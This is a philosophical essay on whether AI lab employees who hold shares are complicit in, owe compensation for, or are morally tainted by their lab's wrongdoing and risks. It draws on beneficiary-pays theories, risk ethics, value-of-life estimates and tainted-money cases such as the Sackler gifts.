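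The theory draws on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they may not aim at. The standard example contrasts a pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror with one who bombs a military depot, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Unterreiner takes a closer parallel from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. C is about to do A 12 units of harm, and B can prevent it only by doing A 7 units of harm first. B seems to owe A nothing if B acts to spare A the worse injury, but does seem to owe compensation if B acts out of spite and is glad of the excuse, although A suffers the same 7 units either way.

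In an earlier version, which won an Oxford essay prize, Unterreiner called this the will theory, on which what beneficiaries owe varies with the "quality of will" behind their decision to benefit. In the essay's main example, a manager named Chuck fires an incompetent colleague, Angela, and is promoted for his skill in managing staff. If he fired her for incompetence, he may enjoy the promotion, but if he did it because she is a woman, he owes her compensation. This example gives the theory limited support because Chuck commits a wrong by firing Angela for sexist reasons, so he would owe her something even if nobody had promoted him. The two Goodes are a better test, since neither of them gives anyone cancer.

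The journal version renames the idea the use theory and moves the wrong to a later point, when someone uses the gain for personal enrichment. Acquiring the gain is not in itself the problem. A crooked lawyer who steals a dead mobster's fortune and buys vintage cars with it has wrongly used the proceeds of the mob's crimes. Unterreiner thinks the lawyer would not have committed that wrong if he had given the money to an anti-corruption charity, though he would still be a thief. The same verdict applies without the theft, to a lawyer who wins the fortune in a lottery he entered hoping to get rich.

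The theory would probably clear most lab staff. A rough way to tell whether someone is using a wrong as a means is whether their plan would fail without it. The company in Pasternak's example needs the factory's abuses because they make the goods cheap. The engineer wanted interesting work and a lot of money, and would have had both if the managers had run every test. It would be different for someone who believed the lab's recklessness made it valuable and joined to share in the proceeds. Such motives are hard to prove, even to oneself.

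Without shares, a safety researcher seems to be in the same position as the first Goode. The job exists because AI is dangerous, the researcher is trying to make it less so, and the salary is a side effect. Shares complicate the comparison because they gain value as the lab sells more of its product, whereas Goode's budget grows as people become alarmed about smoking. A closer comparison would be a Goode who developed a less deadly cigarette at a tobacco company and took part of his pay in tobacco stock.

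If Goode holds company stock, he might still be blameless. If he took the job to save lives and the stock came with it, his gain is a side effect of a good aim. Some of that gain may not come from wrongdoing, since a safer cigarette, or an AI model that customers can trust, may sell better for good reasons. But he can no longer say that his pay merely reflects the public's wish to fight the harm. If he learns that part of the stock's rise came from hiding research on cancer, then on Unterreiner's theory it matters what he does with that part of his gain.

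### How shares differ from a salary

Shares give their owner a stake in whether the whole venture succeeds, and American criminal law has treated such a stake as evidence of conspiracy. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court considered whether the owner of a telephone answering service had conspired with customers he knew were prostitutes. The court drew on an earlier Supreme Court judgment about a drug supplier, which distinguished mere knowledge of a crime from "informed and interested cooperation" and held that a "stake in the venture" was not essential to conspiracy but was "not irrelevant" either. The California court decided that the owner's knowledge was not enough to make him a conspirator.

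A stake matters in this reasoning because it suggests what someone wants. A supplier who profits only if the crime goes well probably hopes it will. The engineer's equity supports a weaker inference, because it is a stake in everything the lab does, most of it lawful, and a salaried colleague also wants the lab to stay in business. The shares are evidence that the engineer wants the lab to make money, but not that the engineer wants it to skip tests.

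Equity may also help pay for the lab's work. A company that pays someone $100,000 in shares keeps $100,000 in cash, which it can spend on chips. If half of Anthropic's $1.7 billion in quarterly staff costs was equity, the company kept about $850 million in cash that quarter. Options can bring in cash too. When the engineer exercised 10,000 of them, the $29,100 exercise price went to Anthropic. If staff exercised all 1.8 billion of their options at the average price of $2.91 and paid in cash, the company would receive about $5.2 billion.

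Unlike the other effects of holding shares, saving the lab money is a contribution, so it counts towards complicity on Lepora and Goodin's account. Each person's contribution is small, and it has little to do with getting rich, since an unpaid volunteer would save the lab more money than the engineer does and nobody would call the volunteer a profiteer.

Shares can also carry votes, which would give an employee some responsibility for how the company uses its power. At Anthropic, an employee's voting power is slight. Before the listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described a plan to give the founders extra votes. Even if every share had one vote, the engineer's 58,750 shares would carry about one in 300,000 of the votes, and an option has no vote until its holder exercises it. Staff who voted together could have more influence.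 But Anthropic's special employee stock has votes and no economic value, so an employee's voting power might bear little relation to the size of their financial stake.

### Does selling end it?

After the engineer sold 10,000 shares in the tender offer of February 2026, nothing the lab did could increase the $170,900 from that sale. If the managers first skipped a test in June, the engineer's gain from the skipped test lies entirely in the remaining shares and options.

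A sale does not remedy wrongs that came before it. If part of the $20 price already reflected a wrong, the engineer now has that part in cash, paid by the buyer. The victims are no better off, so a sale alone could hardly discharge the duty that Barry and Wiens describe. On Pasternak's view, the wrong lies in accepting the gain, which happened before the sale. On Unterreiner's later view, the sale is closer to the moment that matters, because it lets the engineer start spending the gain.

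It also matters who buys the shares. If outside investors buy them, they take over the stake and the lab's cash is unaffected. When OpenAI itself bought shares in August 2026, the money left the company. Those sellers turned their gain into cash and, in a small way, reversed the financing they had provided by accepting shares.

### Two engineers, one job

Mira and Jonas are invented engineers who join a lab on the same day and do identical work on the same models for the same salary. On top of salary, over four years, Mira receives $400,000 in cash and Jonas receives 40,000 shares, worth $10 each when granted. In the second year both learn that their managers are skipping safety tests, and both stay. Somebody later uses one of the models to hurt people. By the end of the fourth year the shares trade at $100, but they would have reached only $90 if the managers had run the tests. Jonas's shares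 are worth $4 million, of which $400,000 comes from the skipped tests, while Mira would have earned the same either way.

| Theory | Who is more to blame? | What do they owe because they gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Kutz: intending to do one's part | Neither | Nothing |
| Lepora and Goodin: knowingly contributing | Jonas very slightly, if the cash he saved the lab helped it | Nothing |
| Butt: the beneficiary pays principle | Neither | Jonas up to $400,000, Mira nothing |
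| Pasternak: choosing to benefit | Jonas, for accepting the gain | Jonas possibly more than $400,000, Mira nothing |
| Unterreiner: using the wrong for oneself | Jonas, if he took the shares mainly to profit from the wrong | More for Jonas if he did, otherwise nothing extra |

Both may also owe the victims something for helping to build the model, and since they did the same work, they should owe about the same.

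Suppose the market falls and the shares end at $5, instead of the $4 they would have reached without the skipped tests. Jonas has $200,000, half as much as Mira, and $40,000 of it comes from the wrong. Pasternak's principle still counts him as a voluntary beneficiary, but not Mira. That is defensible for a debt, because a debt depends on where the money came from, not on who is richer. It is much less plausible for blame. If Jonas's blame grew with his gain, it would rise and fall with the share price for years after he finished the work. Pasternak could avoid this by saying that accepting any gain is equally wrong, whatever its size, but then equity would add as much blame for a cook with ten shares as for a founder with millions.

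Mira's position is also less clean than the table suggests. If the lab would have gone bankrupt without the early release, her pay after that date also came from the wrongdoing, and she knew it. Salaries are safer than shares in this respect only while the employer could have paid them without the wrongdoing.

The most important effect of equity may be that it keeps staff at the lab, which the assumption that Jonas and Mira do identical work leaves out. Without unvested shares to lose, Jonas might have resigned in the second year, since he would have given up only a salary that other firms would match. If the shares kept him there, they led him to contribute more, and he would bear more blame on almost any theory. But the blame would be for the additional work, and a large enough cash bonus for staying could have had the same effect on Mira.

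### Whether a good reason for the job covers the shares

All this assumes that working for a lab that does wrong is itself wrong, and some people who take the danger seriously disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and joined Anthropic in November 2025, planning to help design the character of its model Claude. When he announced the move, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future at 10% or more, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

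Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading lab can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and press for regulation, and he judges that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race between labs. But his case for working there doesn't depend on this being true. He grants that someone who joins a harmful organisation will, by default, strengthen whatever it is already doing, but a particular person's work may push the other way. Their working there can then do good even if the organisation as a whole does harm.

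It might still be wrong to join such an organisation, however much good one does inside it. Carlsmith answers this mainly with an intuition. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and it seems to him that they are right to be there. He gives little reason for someone who doesn't share this intuition to adopt it, and he acknowledges that people who reason this way need to correct for bias. The argument also applies to some jobs far better than others. A researcher looking for signs of deception in a model may work against a lab's general direction, while an engineer who makes the next model more capable furthers it.

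Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies doing the work, and holding shares is not part of the work. A doctor who treats inmates at an unjust prison that sells the products of their forced labour may be right to work there and to take a salary for it. If the prison also offered the doctor 1% of its profits, the good done in the clinic would not be a reason to accept. The doctor would need a further reason, such as a plan to spend the money on the prisoners' appeals.

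The comparison is harsher than the facts about any lab, whose profits come mostly from customers who willingly pay for a useful product, but it shows that the job and the shares need separate defences. The shares are sometimes easy to defend, because an employer may offer no cash in their place, and someone who is right to take the job need not work for half of what it pays. An employee might add that colleagues will listen more readily to a call for caution from someone who would also lose money by it. Carlsmith treats the shares as a separate decision, and his reasons for accepting them include his own and his family's security and the good the money could do. These ordinary reasons for wanting to be paid would justify the shares if the lab's gains were honest, but they can't make up for a wrong done to someone else. A person who relies on them therefore has to think that the lab's risks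 either wrong nobody or have little to do with what the shares are worth.

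## Does it matter that the gain comes from a risk and not from a harm?

Mira and Jonas helped build a model that somebody used to hurt people, so Jonas could owe his $400,000 to the victims. The hypothetical engineer already has the cash from the tender offer, but the catastrophe that many lab staff fear has not happened. If it never does, the engineer will have profited from a danger that hurt nobody. The worst catastrophe would leave nobody alive to pay or receive compensation.

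### What is left of the debt

The usual form of the beneficiary pays principle fails in both cases. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, distinguishes a victim-centred version from a beneficiary-centred one. In the victim-centred version, which most philosophers in the debate prefer, beneficiaries give up a gain to compensate the victim. The duty therefore lapses if the victim no longer exists or nobody can identify them. This has a perverse result for AI, because shareholders could owe a great deal after an accident that killed a thousand people but nothing after one that killed everyone.

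Butt's principle and Barry and Wiens's test also apply only when there is an actual victim. Staff could set aside money for future victims, which would be useful after a limited accident but not after extinction.

In the beneficiary-centred version, keeping a gain that came from an injustice is wrong in itself, so people should give it up even if there is no victim to receive it. This version still requires an injustice, and a danger that comes to nothing may not be one. But people can do wrong by risking harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of someone who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is below. Most people would call that wrong even if the brick hit an empty pavement.

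In *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, Bazargan-Forward (2020) suggests what someone might owe for a wrong that does no damage. A man ignores the owner's signs, takes a shortcut across a meadow and catches his bus on time. One crossing does no discernible harm. But on Bazargan-Forward's principle, a wrongdoer owes the victim the value of the use he made of her without her consent, as well as the cost of any damage. Anyone else who gained from that use owes the value of their own gain. So the man owes the owner whatever catching the bus was worth to him. In a variant, the bus takes him to a film premiere for which tickets cost $500 but he would have paid $10,000, so it is hard to say how much he owes even in a simple case.

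A lab saves money by putting other people at risk without having to insure their lives against what its models might do. This is a less direct use of the public than the man's use of the meadow, since the lab would earn as much from its customers if everyone else lived on another planet. But if it counts as using them, shareholders could owe something before anyone gets hurt.

Pasternak's and Unterreiner's theories adapt more easily to cases of risk. Someone can accept a gain from reckless conduct, or set out to profit from it, whether or not it causes harm. It is less clear what such a person would owe. In Pasternak's factory case, the workers' unpaid compensation gives some idea of the amount, but when a risk hasn't led to harm, there is no loss to measure.

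### Who should bear the risk of a profitable activity?

Under an old maxim of the common law, whoever enjoys the benefit of something ought also to bear its burden. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they caused even if they weren't at fault, and one similar defence of it is that it puts the costs of a risky activity on those who carry it out. Couto describes an American case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, in which a captain kept his ship moored to a dock during a storm to save the crew and the vessel. He was right to do so, but the ship damaged the dock, and the dock's owner won compensation.

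Couto compares strict liability with the beneficiary pays principle through an invented accident. Elisabeth pushes Betty into the road and leaves the country. Adam, riding his motorcycle carefully, hits Betty, and she misses a job interview. Jennifer, the only other candidate, gets the job. Neither Adam nor Jennifer is at fault. Under strict liability, Adam would have to pay because he caused the injury, while under the beneficiary pays principle, Jennifer would have to pay because she gained from it. Couto argues that people who accept strict liability because causing harm connects someone to it, even innocently, have a strong reason to accept the beneficiary pays principle too.

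Couto thinks it is not enough to say that leaving Betty to bear the whole cost would be worse, because that would justify making anyone else pay, including everybody who shares her birthday. Couto relies instead on a judgment about a particular connection. In Couto's example, terrorists injure people and then, as planned, send cheques for €10,000 to ten strangers chosen at random. Couto thinks a stranger who received one would feel that they owed the victims at least an explanation for keeping the money.

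All of these cases involve a harm. If the storm had died down before the ship damaged the dock, the captain would have had no damage to pay for. Suppose instead that a broadcaster secretly points a gun at a sleeping man, with a 1% chance that it will fire, and takes bets on the result. The gun doesn't fire, and the broadcaster sends a stranger €10,000 of the takings. Many people would still hesitate to keep the money, which suggests that Couto's judgment doesn't depend entirely on injury. But Couto writes only about innocent beneficiaries, so the comparison fits the stranger, or the engineer's sister, better than an employee who helped arrange the bet.

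The law can sometimes act before a risk does any damage. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* recommends that regulators set penalties according to what people would pay to avoid a risk. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, on average one will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the danger, the group values preventing that death at $9 million. A company that broke safety rules and created this danger could be fined $9 million even if everyone survived.

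Company law, however, protects shareholders from most of the burden. They can lose the value of their shares, but victims usually can't recover more from them. The share price also doesn't reflect much of the danger. A 1% chance of human extinction lowers an AI lab's expected future profits by about 1%, the same as it does a bakery's. The lab's investors therefore have little more financial reason to worry about it than the bakery's do.

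### When may people put others at risk?

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car through a town. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each resident a veto over all traffic. So Hansson looks for the conditions under which someone may override the right.

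One common answer is that the total benefit must exceed the total risk. Hansson objects with the example of a polluting factory in Sweden that is good for the country overall, although its neighbours bear all the danger to health and get little of the money. Requiring each risky activity to benefit everyone it endangers would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. But people can exchange risks. One person accepts the traffic because she drives too. Another never buys what the nearby factory makes, but tolerates it because he uses products from a factory near someone else.

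Even a system of exchanges that benefits everyone can be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore proposes that exposing a person to a risk is permissible only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

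The worst danger from AI falls on everyone, but the money goes mainly to a few. Hansson would count that against the labs, and he notes that it makes a moral difference whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to earn a fortune. But his condition applies to a whole system, and a lab employee could argue that the system includes taxes on the shares, useful products and new medicines. Hansson leaves open how large a share of such advantages would be fair.

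William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, sets a stricter standard in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He rejects imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. A benefit 1.1 times as large as the downside would not be enough, but one ten times as large might be if independent reviewers check the case.

### A shareholder and a bystander

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, shows how to put a price on the danger. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so a 1% risk of death has an expected cost of $100,000 per person. The 1% is an illustration. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

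Suppose everyone faces a 1% risk of dying from AI. A lab employee gains $5 million from shares, and a bystander gains $10,000 from cheaper services and a slightly larger pension. The last row of the table adds a medicine, discovered with AI, that lowers each person's risk of dying from other causes by two percentage points.

| | Shareholder | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in money | $5,000,000 | $10,000 |
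| Expected cost of a 1% risk of death | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Balance | $4,900,000 gain | $90,000 loss |
| Balance with the medicine | $5,100,000 gain | $110,000 gain |

Without the medicine, the shareholder and the bystander together gain $4.81 million. That would satisfy someone who looked only at the total, but the arrangement fails Hansson's condition because the bystander loses. The shareholder could use the $4.9 million to compensate her and at most 53 others like her. There are about 1.5 million people in the world for each Anthropic employee, far too many to compensate this way.

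The company couldn't compensate them either. Paying $100,000 to each of some 340 million Americans alone would cost $34 trillion, more than twenty times Anthropic's value when it listed.

The same arithmetic gives absurd results when the risk is large. It implies that the shareholder should accept up to a 50% chance of death for $5 million, which few people would. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies derive their $10 million figure from what people pay to avoid much smaller risks, often around 1 in 10,000. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* calls the figure "a local measure" because people would pay far more per unit of risk to escape certain or very likely death.

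Even a 1% risk is large enough to distort the calculation. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates that someone with $60,000 would pay about $48,600 to remove a 1% risk of dying within the year, since nobody can spend money they don't have. Hammitt doubts that a household could spend that much. But the lab is adding to the bystander's risk, so the amount she would accept in return matters more than the amount she would pay to avoid it. If she has $60,000, the same formula gives about $260,000 for an extra 1% risk, which is about $250,000 more than her $10,000.

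These prices also depend on wealth. If what people would pay to avoid a risk rises in proportion to their wealth, as Hammitt assumes in that calculation, endangering someone with a tenth of the wealth costs about a tenth as much. A company could then improve its balance by shifting the danger onto poorer people, which is hard to call equitable. Using $10 million for everyone avoids this, but the figure no longer reflects what each person would pay.

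Some writers adjust the value of life for very small risks too. The American judge Richard Posner valued each life at $50,000 when he assessed the remote chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet, reasoning that people demand little or nothing for bearing minuscule risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal paper about that danger, answers that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss is. A lab that used Posner's figure and thought its next model carried only a tiny risk could count the danger to each person as almost nothing.

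Hansson points out that weighing deaths by their probability works well for road safety, where many small accidents average out over time, but human extinction can happen at most once, so it can't average out. Weighing deaths this way also leaves out people who would never be born. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one, the share of national income worth spending each year to reduce the risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 70% of its yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If people are more averse to risk than that calculation assumes, society should either not build the technology or give up almost everything to make it safe.

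The $100,000 is therefore a poor guide to what anyone owes. It is more useful for showing that a risk can be a good deal for one person and a terrible one for another, even when both would die in the same disaster.

### Staff run the risk too, and the public gains

Lab staff often point out that they and their families face the same risk as everyone else. This matters, because someone who endangers only strangers seems more callous than someone who shares the danger. But the shareholder chose to take the job and receives $5 million for running the risk, about nineteen times what the bystander would ask to accept it. A mountaineer may risk her own life for a prize, but sharing the danger would not justify tying a sleeping stranger to her rope.

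The better reply is that the public may gain far more from AI than a few thousand dollars. Jones summarises his earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. With the medicine, the bystander comes out $110,000 ahead and has reason to want AI development to continue. The shareholder still gains 46 times as much, which may or may not be fair, since the shareholder also did years of work. But the benefits have to be real and reach the people who bear the risk. If the medicine is still ten years away and the danger comes first, the bystander might reasonably prefer to wait.

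It also matters how much of the danger a particular lab adds. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can use the common defence that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. If one lab's withdrawal would reduce the bystander's risk only from 1% to 0.99%, then that lab costs her $1,000, not $100,000, and her $10,000 may cover it. If its presence makes the race safer, she gains. But if every lab uses this argument and is wrong, she faces the full 1% risk while each lab claims to add no more than a little to it.

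### Pension savers and index funds

Almost anyone with a pension may now profit from AI. Broad index funds have long held Alphabet, which owns part of Anthropic, and any investor can now buy Anthropic stock. A teacher with $200,000 in a pension fund that keeps 5% of its money in AI companies gains $10,000 if those companies' shares double. If profiting from the risk is enough to make someone guilty, she is guilty too, and the accusation loses most of its point.

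The size of the teacher's gain does distinguish her from the shareholder. Her $10,000 is far too little to compensate for the danger to her own life, so she is more like a victim with a small consolation than a profiteer. But an investor with $500 million in the same fund would have $25 million in AI companies and could make more from them than most lab staff. The size of a gain affects how much someone might fairly have to give back, whether that person is a rich outsider or an employee.

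Choice separates staff from savers a little better. The teacher's employer may have enrolled her automatically in a fund she has never looked at, whereas the engineer applied for the job and accepted the options. But keeping a gain is also a choice, as Couto points out. The teacher could move her pension if she learned what was in it and her plan allowed it. An investor who bought Anthropic stock on its first day of trading because they expected a reckless race to be profitable chose the gain at least as deliberately as the engineer.

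They differ most clearly in their influence over the risk. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into three roles that can overlap: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The teacher is exposed and benefits slightly. A villager with no pension and no access to AI may only be exposed. A lab's chief executive has all three roles, and can raise the danger to everyone else while keeping much of the reward. Saunders objects to this combination in particular, and argues that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake should never be the only ones involved in such decisions.

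Most staff have more influence than the teacher and less than the chief executive. A researcher who can delay a release by reporting a failed test has real influence, while a cook at the lab has hardly more than the teacher, even if the cook's shares are worth $5 million. On Hansson's view, the cook may have received an unfairly large part of the rewards from a danger that everyone bears. That could be a good reason to tax the cook's gain or share it more widely, but it wouldn't make the cook responsible for the decision to take the risk.

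## Can money be tainted?

Even if a tax took away the unfair part of the cook's gain, some people would still feel that the rest was somehow unclean. The grandson of the chemical works' shareholder feels the same about the house her dividends bought. Suppose his family has since paid everything it owed to the people along the poisoned river. If something is still wrong with his position, it can't be guilt or an unpaid debt.

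That would leave moral taint. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah introduced the idea into the modern literature, and one of his examples concerned shareholders. *Racism and Moral Pollution* (Appiah, 1991) followed a decade of argument over whether to sell stock in companies that did business in South Africa. In Appiah's view, as summarised in *Professional Ethics and Complicity in Wrongdoing* (Mellema, 2008), the shareholders were not responsible for the harm that apartheid did, but they lost some of their moral integrity through their connection with the people who practised it. On this view, shame was a more fitting response than guilt, which did not apply because the shareholders had done nothing themselves.

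Philosophers disagree about what this loss of integrity involves. Appiah means the integrity a person shows to the public, and he treats removing taint as a symbolic act that nobody is obliged to perform. Marina Oshana replied in *Moral Taint* (2006) that taint also concerns whether a person's view of themselves is authentic. According to *Feeling Responsible* (2024), a paper on regret for other people's harms, Oshana holds people responsible if they refuse to examine their attitude to their community, even if they never chose to join it. A shareholder who tells nobody about the shares might escape taint on Appiah's view, but is unlikely to on Oshana's.

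Larry May, who also writes about the responsibility of group members, distinguishes taints by what a person could do about them. The teacher who has never checked what her pension fund holds may not know she has any connection with an AI lab. The engineer's sister knows about her 1,000 shares and could sell them, though the sale would have no noticeable effect on a company worth $1.5 trillion. May thinks people like the sister are responsible for how they respond to the connection, even if ending it would change nothing. But ignorance does not prevent taint. In *Tainted by the Sins of Our Fathers?* (2014), an episode of the radio programme Philosophy Talk, he gave the example of Oedipus, who killed his father and slept with his mother without knowing who they were, and was tainted but not to blame.

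Aquinas's list of accomplices includes people, such as those who stay silent, who often do too little to be responsible for the result. Mellema uses the idea of taint to cover these cases. In one of his examples, an employee boasts to a colleague that he has wrongly obtained a permit for a disabled parking space, and she says nothing. It would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for where he parks, but she could easily have shown disapproval, and Mellema thinks that failing to do so can taint her.

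### What a share certificate could carry

Suppose the sister's shares came as a paper certificate, and that the lab has acted wrongly. Calling the certificate tainted could mean at least three things.

Taint could mean that the certificate stains whoever holds it, whatever they know or intend. The stain is then surprisingly hard to remove. The philosopher Steven Cahn described the difficulty in 1987, and Futility Closet's *The Divestiture Puzzle* (2011) gives a short version. If owning stock in an immoral company is wrong, then selling it helps the buyer to do wrong. Giving up the shares altogether spreads their value among the remaining shareholders, which makes their position worse. If the stain also follows the money, then the sister's sale has left both the shares and her $87,640 in cash stained. If it doesn't, she can remove a serious moral stain within a day by selling her shares.

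The certificate could instead be evidence of what she is willing to tolerate. When her sibling gives it to her, it shows nothing about her. It shows more if she reads a year later that the lab skipped its safety tests, believes the report, and keeps the shares because they are going up. Even then there may be an innocent explanation, such as a plan to question the managers at the annual meeting. Shares in a lockup are poor evidence about their owner, because she can't sell them. Cahn's puzzle is also much weaker here, because a buyer who honestly believes that the lab behaves well doesn't show the same indifference by buying. But on this reading the certificate doesn't damage her character. If she cares more about the money than about the people who might get hurt, she already did before she owned the shares, and they only revealed it.

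Or the certificate could give her a reason to respond. She might sell it and explain why, disclose it when she argues about AI, or do something for the people the lab has hurt. A beneficiary may owe some of the same things, but this reason doesn't depend on her having gained. If she had bought the shares and they halved in value the next day, she would have no profit to hand over, but she could still have a reason to make clear that the lab was acting without her approval.

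*Feeling Responsible* supports a mild version of this. In its main example, a schoolgirl named Martha is disturbed to learn about the atomic bombings of Japan, and more disturbed when her parents tell her that her grandfather worked on the bomb. She has done nothing to feel guilty about. The paper suggests that she feels a kind of regret, stronger than a stranger's because he was her grandfather, and that this regret makes her want to find out more and think about the connection. Her regret doesn't prove that she owes anyone anything.

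### The Sackler gifts

Museums have had to decide what to do about donations seen as tainted. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue Pharma, gave large sums to museums and universities. Purdue sold OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that many people say helped cause the American overdose crisis. In early 2019 dozens of organisations began to refuse the family's gifts. New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art turned down future donations but would not return earlier ones, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas. UnHerd reported that the photographer Nan Goldin and fellow activists wanted the Guggenheim, another New York museum, to refuse the money and remove the Sackler name from anything the family had paid for.

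If taint spreads by contact, the Met's policy makes little sense, since the old money came from the same family as the new. The policy is easier to defend if taint is evidence of what the museum will tolerate. A curator who accepted a gift in 2019 might have shown indifference to the harm, but one who accepted a gift before anyone outside the company knew about it did not. Returning the old money would also have made the Sacklers richer without helping anyone addicted to the drug. Taking down the name, by contrast, directly addresses the museum's connection to the family, because the name publicly honours them for as long as it stays on the wall.

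In 1905 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave money to the missionary arm of the Congregationalist Church, and the minister Washington Gladden led a campaign to reject it because of how Rockefeller had made it. The Johnson Center, which studies philanthropy, credits the dispute with popularising the phrase "tainted money".

After the discovery that MIT had taken donations from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguished the donor's character from the source of the money. A violent criminal may have earned a fortune honestly, while a donor with no convictions may have made one by hurting people. Lessig suggested that an institution that accepts money made through harm should at least keep the gift anonymous, so that the donor can't use it to improve their reputation.

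For *When tainted money should fund public goods* (2023), Rahwan and Leuker asked 2,566 American laypeople and 694 professional fundraisers whether an institution should accept a donation from an imaginary donor. Each person read about one donor. Some donors were chief executives convicted of investment fraud. Others ran companies with no recent convictions, which some people thought were changing society for the better and others worried about because of privacy, the environment or racism. Both groups broadly rejected the criminals' money and accepted money from the controversial executives. A gift from an AI lab's employee would probably fall into the second category at present, since people disagree in much the same way about whether the labs do good. The findings therefore suggest that a museum's visitors would tolerate such a gift, but they don't show whether the museum should accept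 it.

Anonymity made only a small difference in either group. If people objected to tainted gifts mainly because the gifts improve the donor's reputation, keeping the name secret should have weakened their objections more. Perhaps they were reacting to the money itself, though some may have thought secrecy was a further wrong. The fundraisers were also more reluctant to accept large gifts than small ones, even though a large gift can do more good.

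### Does money remember where it came from?

Rahwan and Leuker write that money is "not truly fungible", meaning that people don't treat one dollar as interchangeable with another. They cite an experiment in which one-year-olds preferred one cookie from a good puppet to two from an evil one. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* describes research in which adults offered less for objects that immoral people had owned. In another experiment, participants could earn money by letting the experimenter give painful electric shocks to them or to someone else, and most preferred to take the shocks themselves.

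Someone who accepts payment for another person's electric shocks has agreed to that person's pain, so the objection to taking the money is more than a feeling. A baker who later receives the same cash from the participant is in a different position, because the baker had no part in the agreement and refusing the cash wouldn't undo the shocks.

In May's example, a man inherits a watch that his grandfather stole from another man's grandfather. The other family may have a claim to that particular watch because of its history, as John had to his stolen car. People rarely have a claim like that to a particular dollar. When the sister's $87,640 reaches her bank account, it mixes with her wages, and no fact about the account settles which money she used to buy lunch. She can still keep track of how much she received and why, which is enough to work out a debt or decide on a gift. The history belongs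 to the transaction, and people who know about the transaction can have reasons to act on it.

If taint travelled with money, very little money would be clean. The American Alliance of Museums makes this point about the fortunes behind museum donations. Property developers may have pushed poorer residents out of their neighbourhoods, food companies may have contributed to obesity, and film studios may have spread harmful stereotypes. A museum that refused money from all these sources might have to close, and calling all of it tainted wouldn't help the museum distinguish a fortune made from opioids from one made from biscuits.

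### Is taint only disgust?

A sceptic could say that we should expect this if taint is disgust that people have mistaken for a moral fact. Asked whether Mother Teresa was wrong to accept money from bad donors, the philosopher Pudner (2008) replied that the only reasons she could imagine for thinking so concerned the consequences, and that even those seemed weak. Pierce (2006), in *Moral Pollution*, was similarly unimpressed by the argument that people should abandon racial terms because of their immoral origins.

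Some evidence suggests that the feeling is unreliable. Uhlmann, Zhu and colleagues (2012), in *Blood is thicker*, asked people whether a wrongdoer's grandchild should help the descendants of his victims. They were more likely to say yes if the grandchild was biologically related to him. But an adopted grandson who grew up in a house bought with the dividends has gained just as much as a biological one, and knows just as much about where the money came from. It is hard to think of a good moral reason to treat them differently, though someone who imagined wrongdoing as carried in the blood would understandably do so.

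This counts heavily against taint by contact, but it leaves open the idea that people can have reasons to distance themselves from a wrong. Suppose the grandson learns about the river, feels nothing, and hangs a portrait of the works' founder in the hall. He hasn't hurt anyone, and a portrait in a private house has little effect, but his neighbours could reasonably think less of him. Anyone who claims to care about the river has a reason, based on their own commitments, not to honour the man who poisoned it. This is roughly what defenders of taint mean by integrity.

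The sceptic can accept all this and still find the word "tainted" misleading. The neighbours blame the grandson for choosing to put up the portrait, but they have no reason to think less of him for being born into the family. The word covers both and makes the second sound as bad as the first. Calling money tainted may also be a poor way to persuade anyone. *Feeling Responsible* recalls that Senator Thad Cochran declined to sponsor an apology for the US Senate's failure to pass laws against lynching, saying that he deplored and regretted the lynchings but was not culpable. The paper's lesson is that people accused of guilt tend to defend themselves, while talk of regret may leave them more willing to consider what they could do.

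### Degrees of taint, and risks that come to nothing

If taint spreads by contact, it has no obvious way of weakening, so the teacher with one AI share in her pension fund would be tainted much as a founder is. Reasons to respond to a wrong vary more sensibly from person to person. *Going the (Ethical) Distance* (Shepski, 2013) argues that people's responsibility for wrongs they enable or benefit from depends on their "ethical distance" from the wrong, and that they should cut the connection once they are clearly responsible. The same idea can apply to taint. The teacher is far from the wrong, and the sister is closer once she learns of it. The cook, who sees the managers every day and could ask them about the tests at lunch, is also closer than the teacher.

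The number of shares matters less than one might expect. Someone who keeps ten shares after learning of a serious wrong may show as much indifference as someone who keeps ten thousand, and possibly more, since giving up ten would cost so little.

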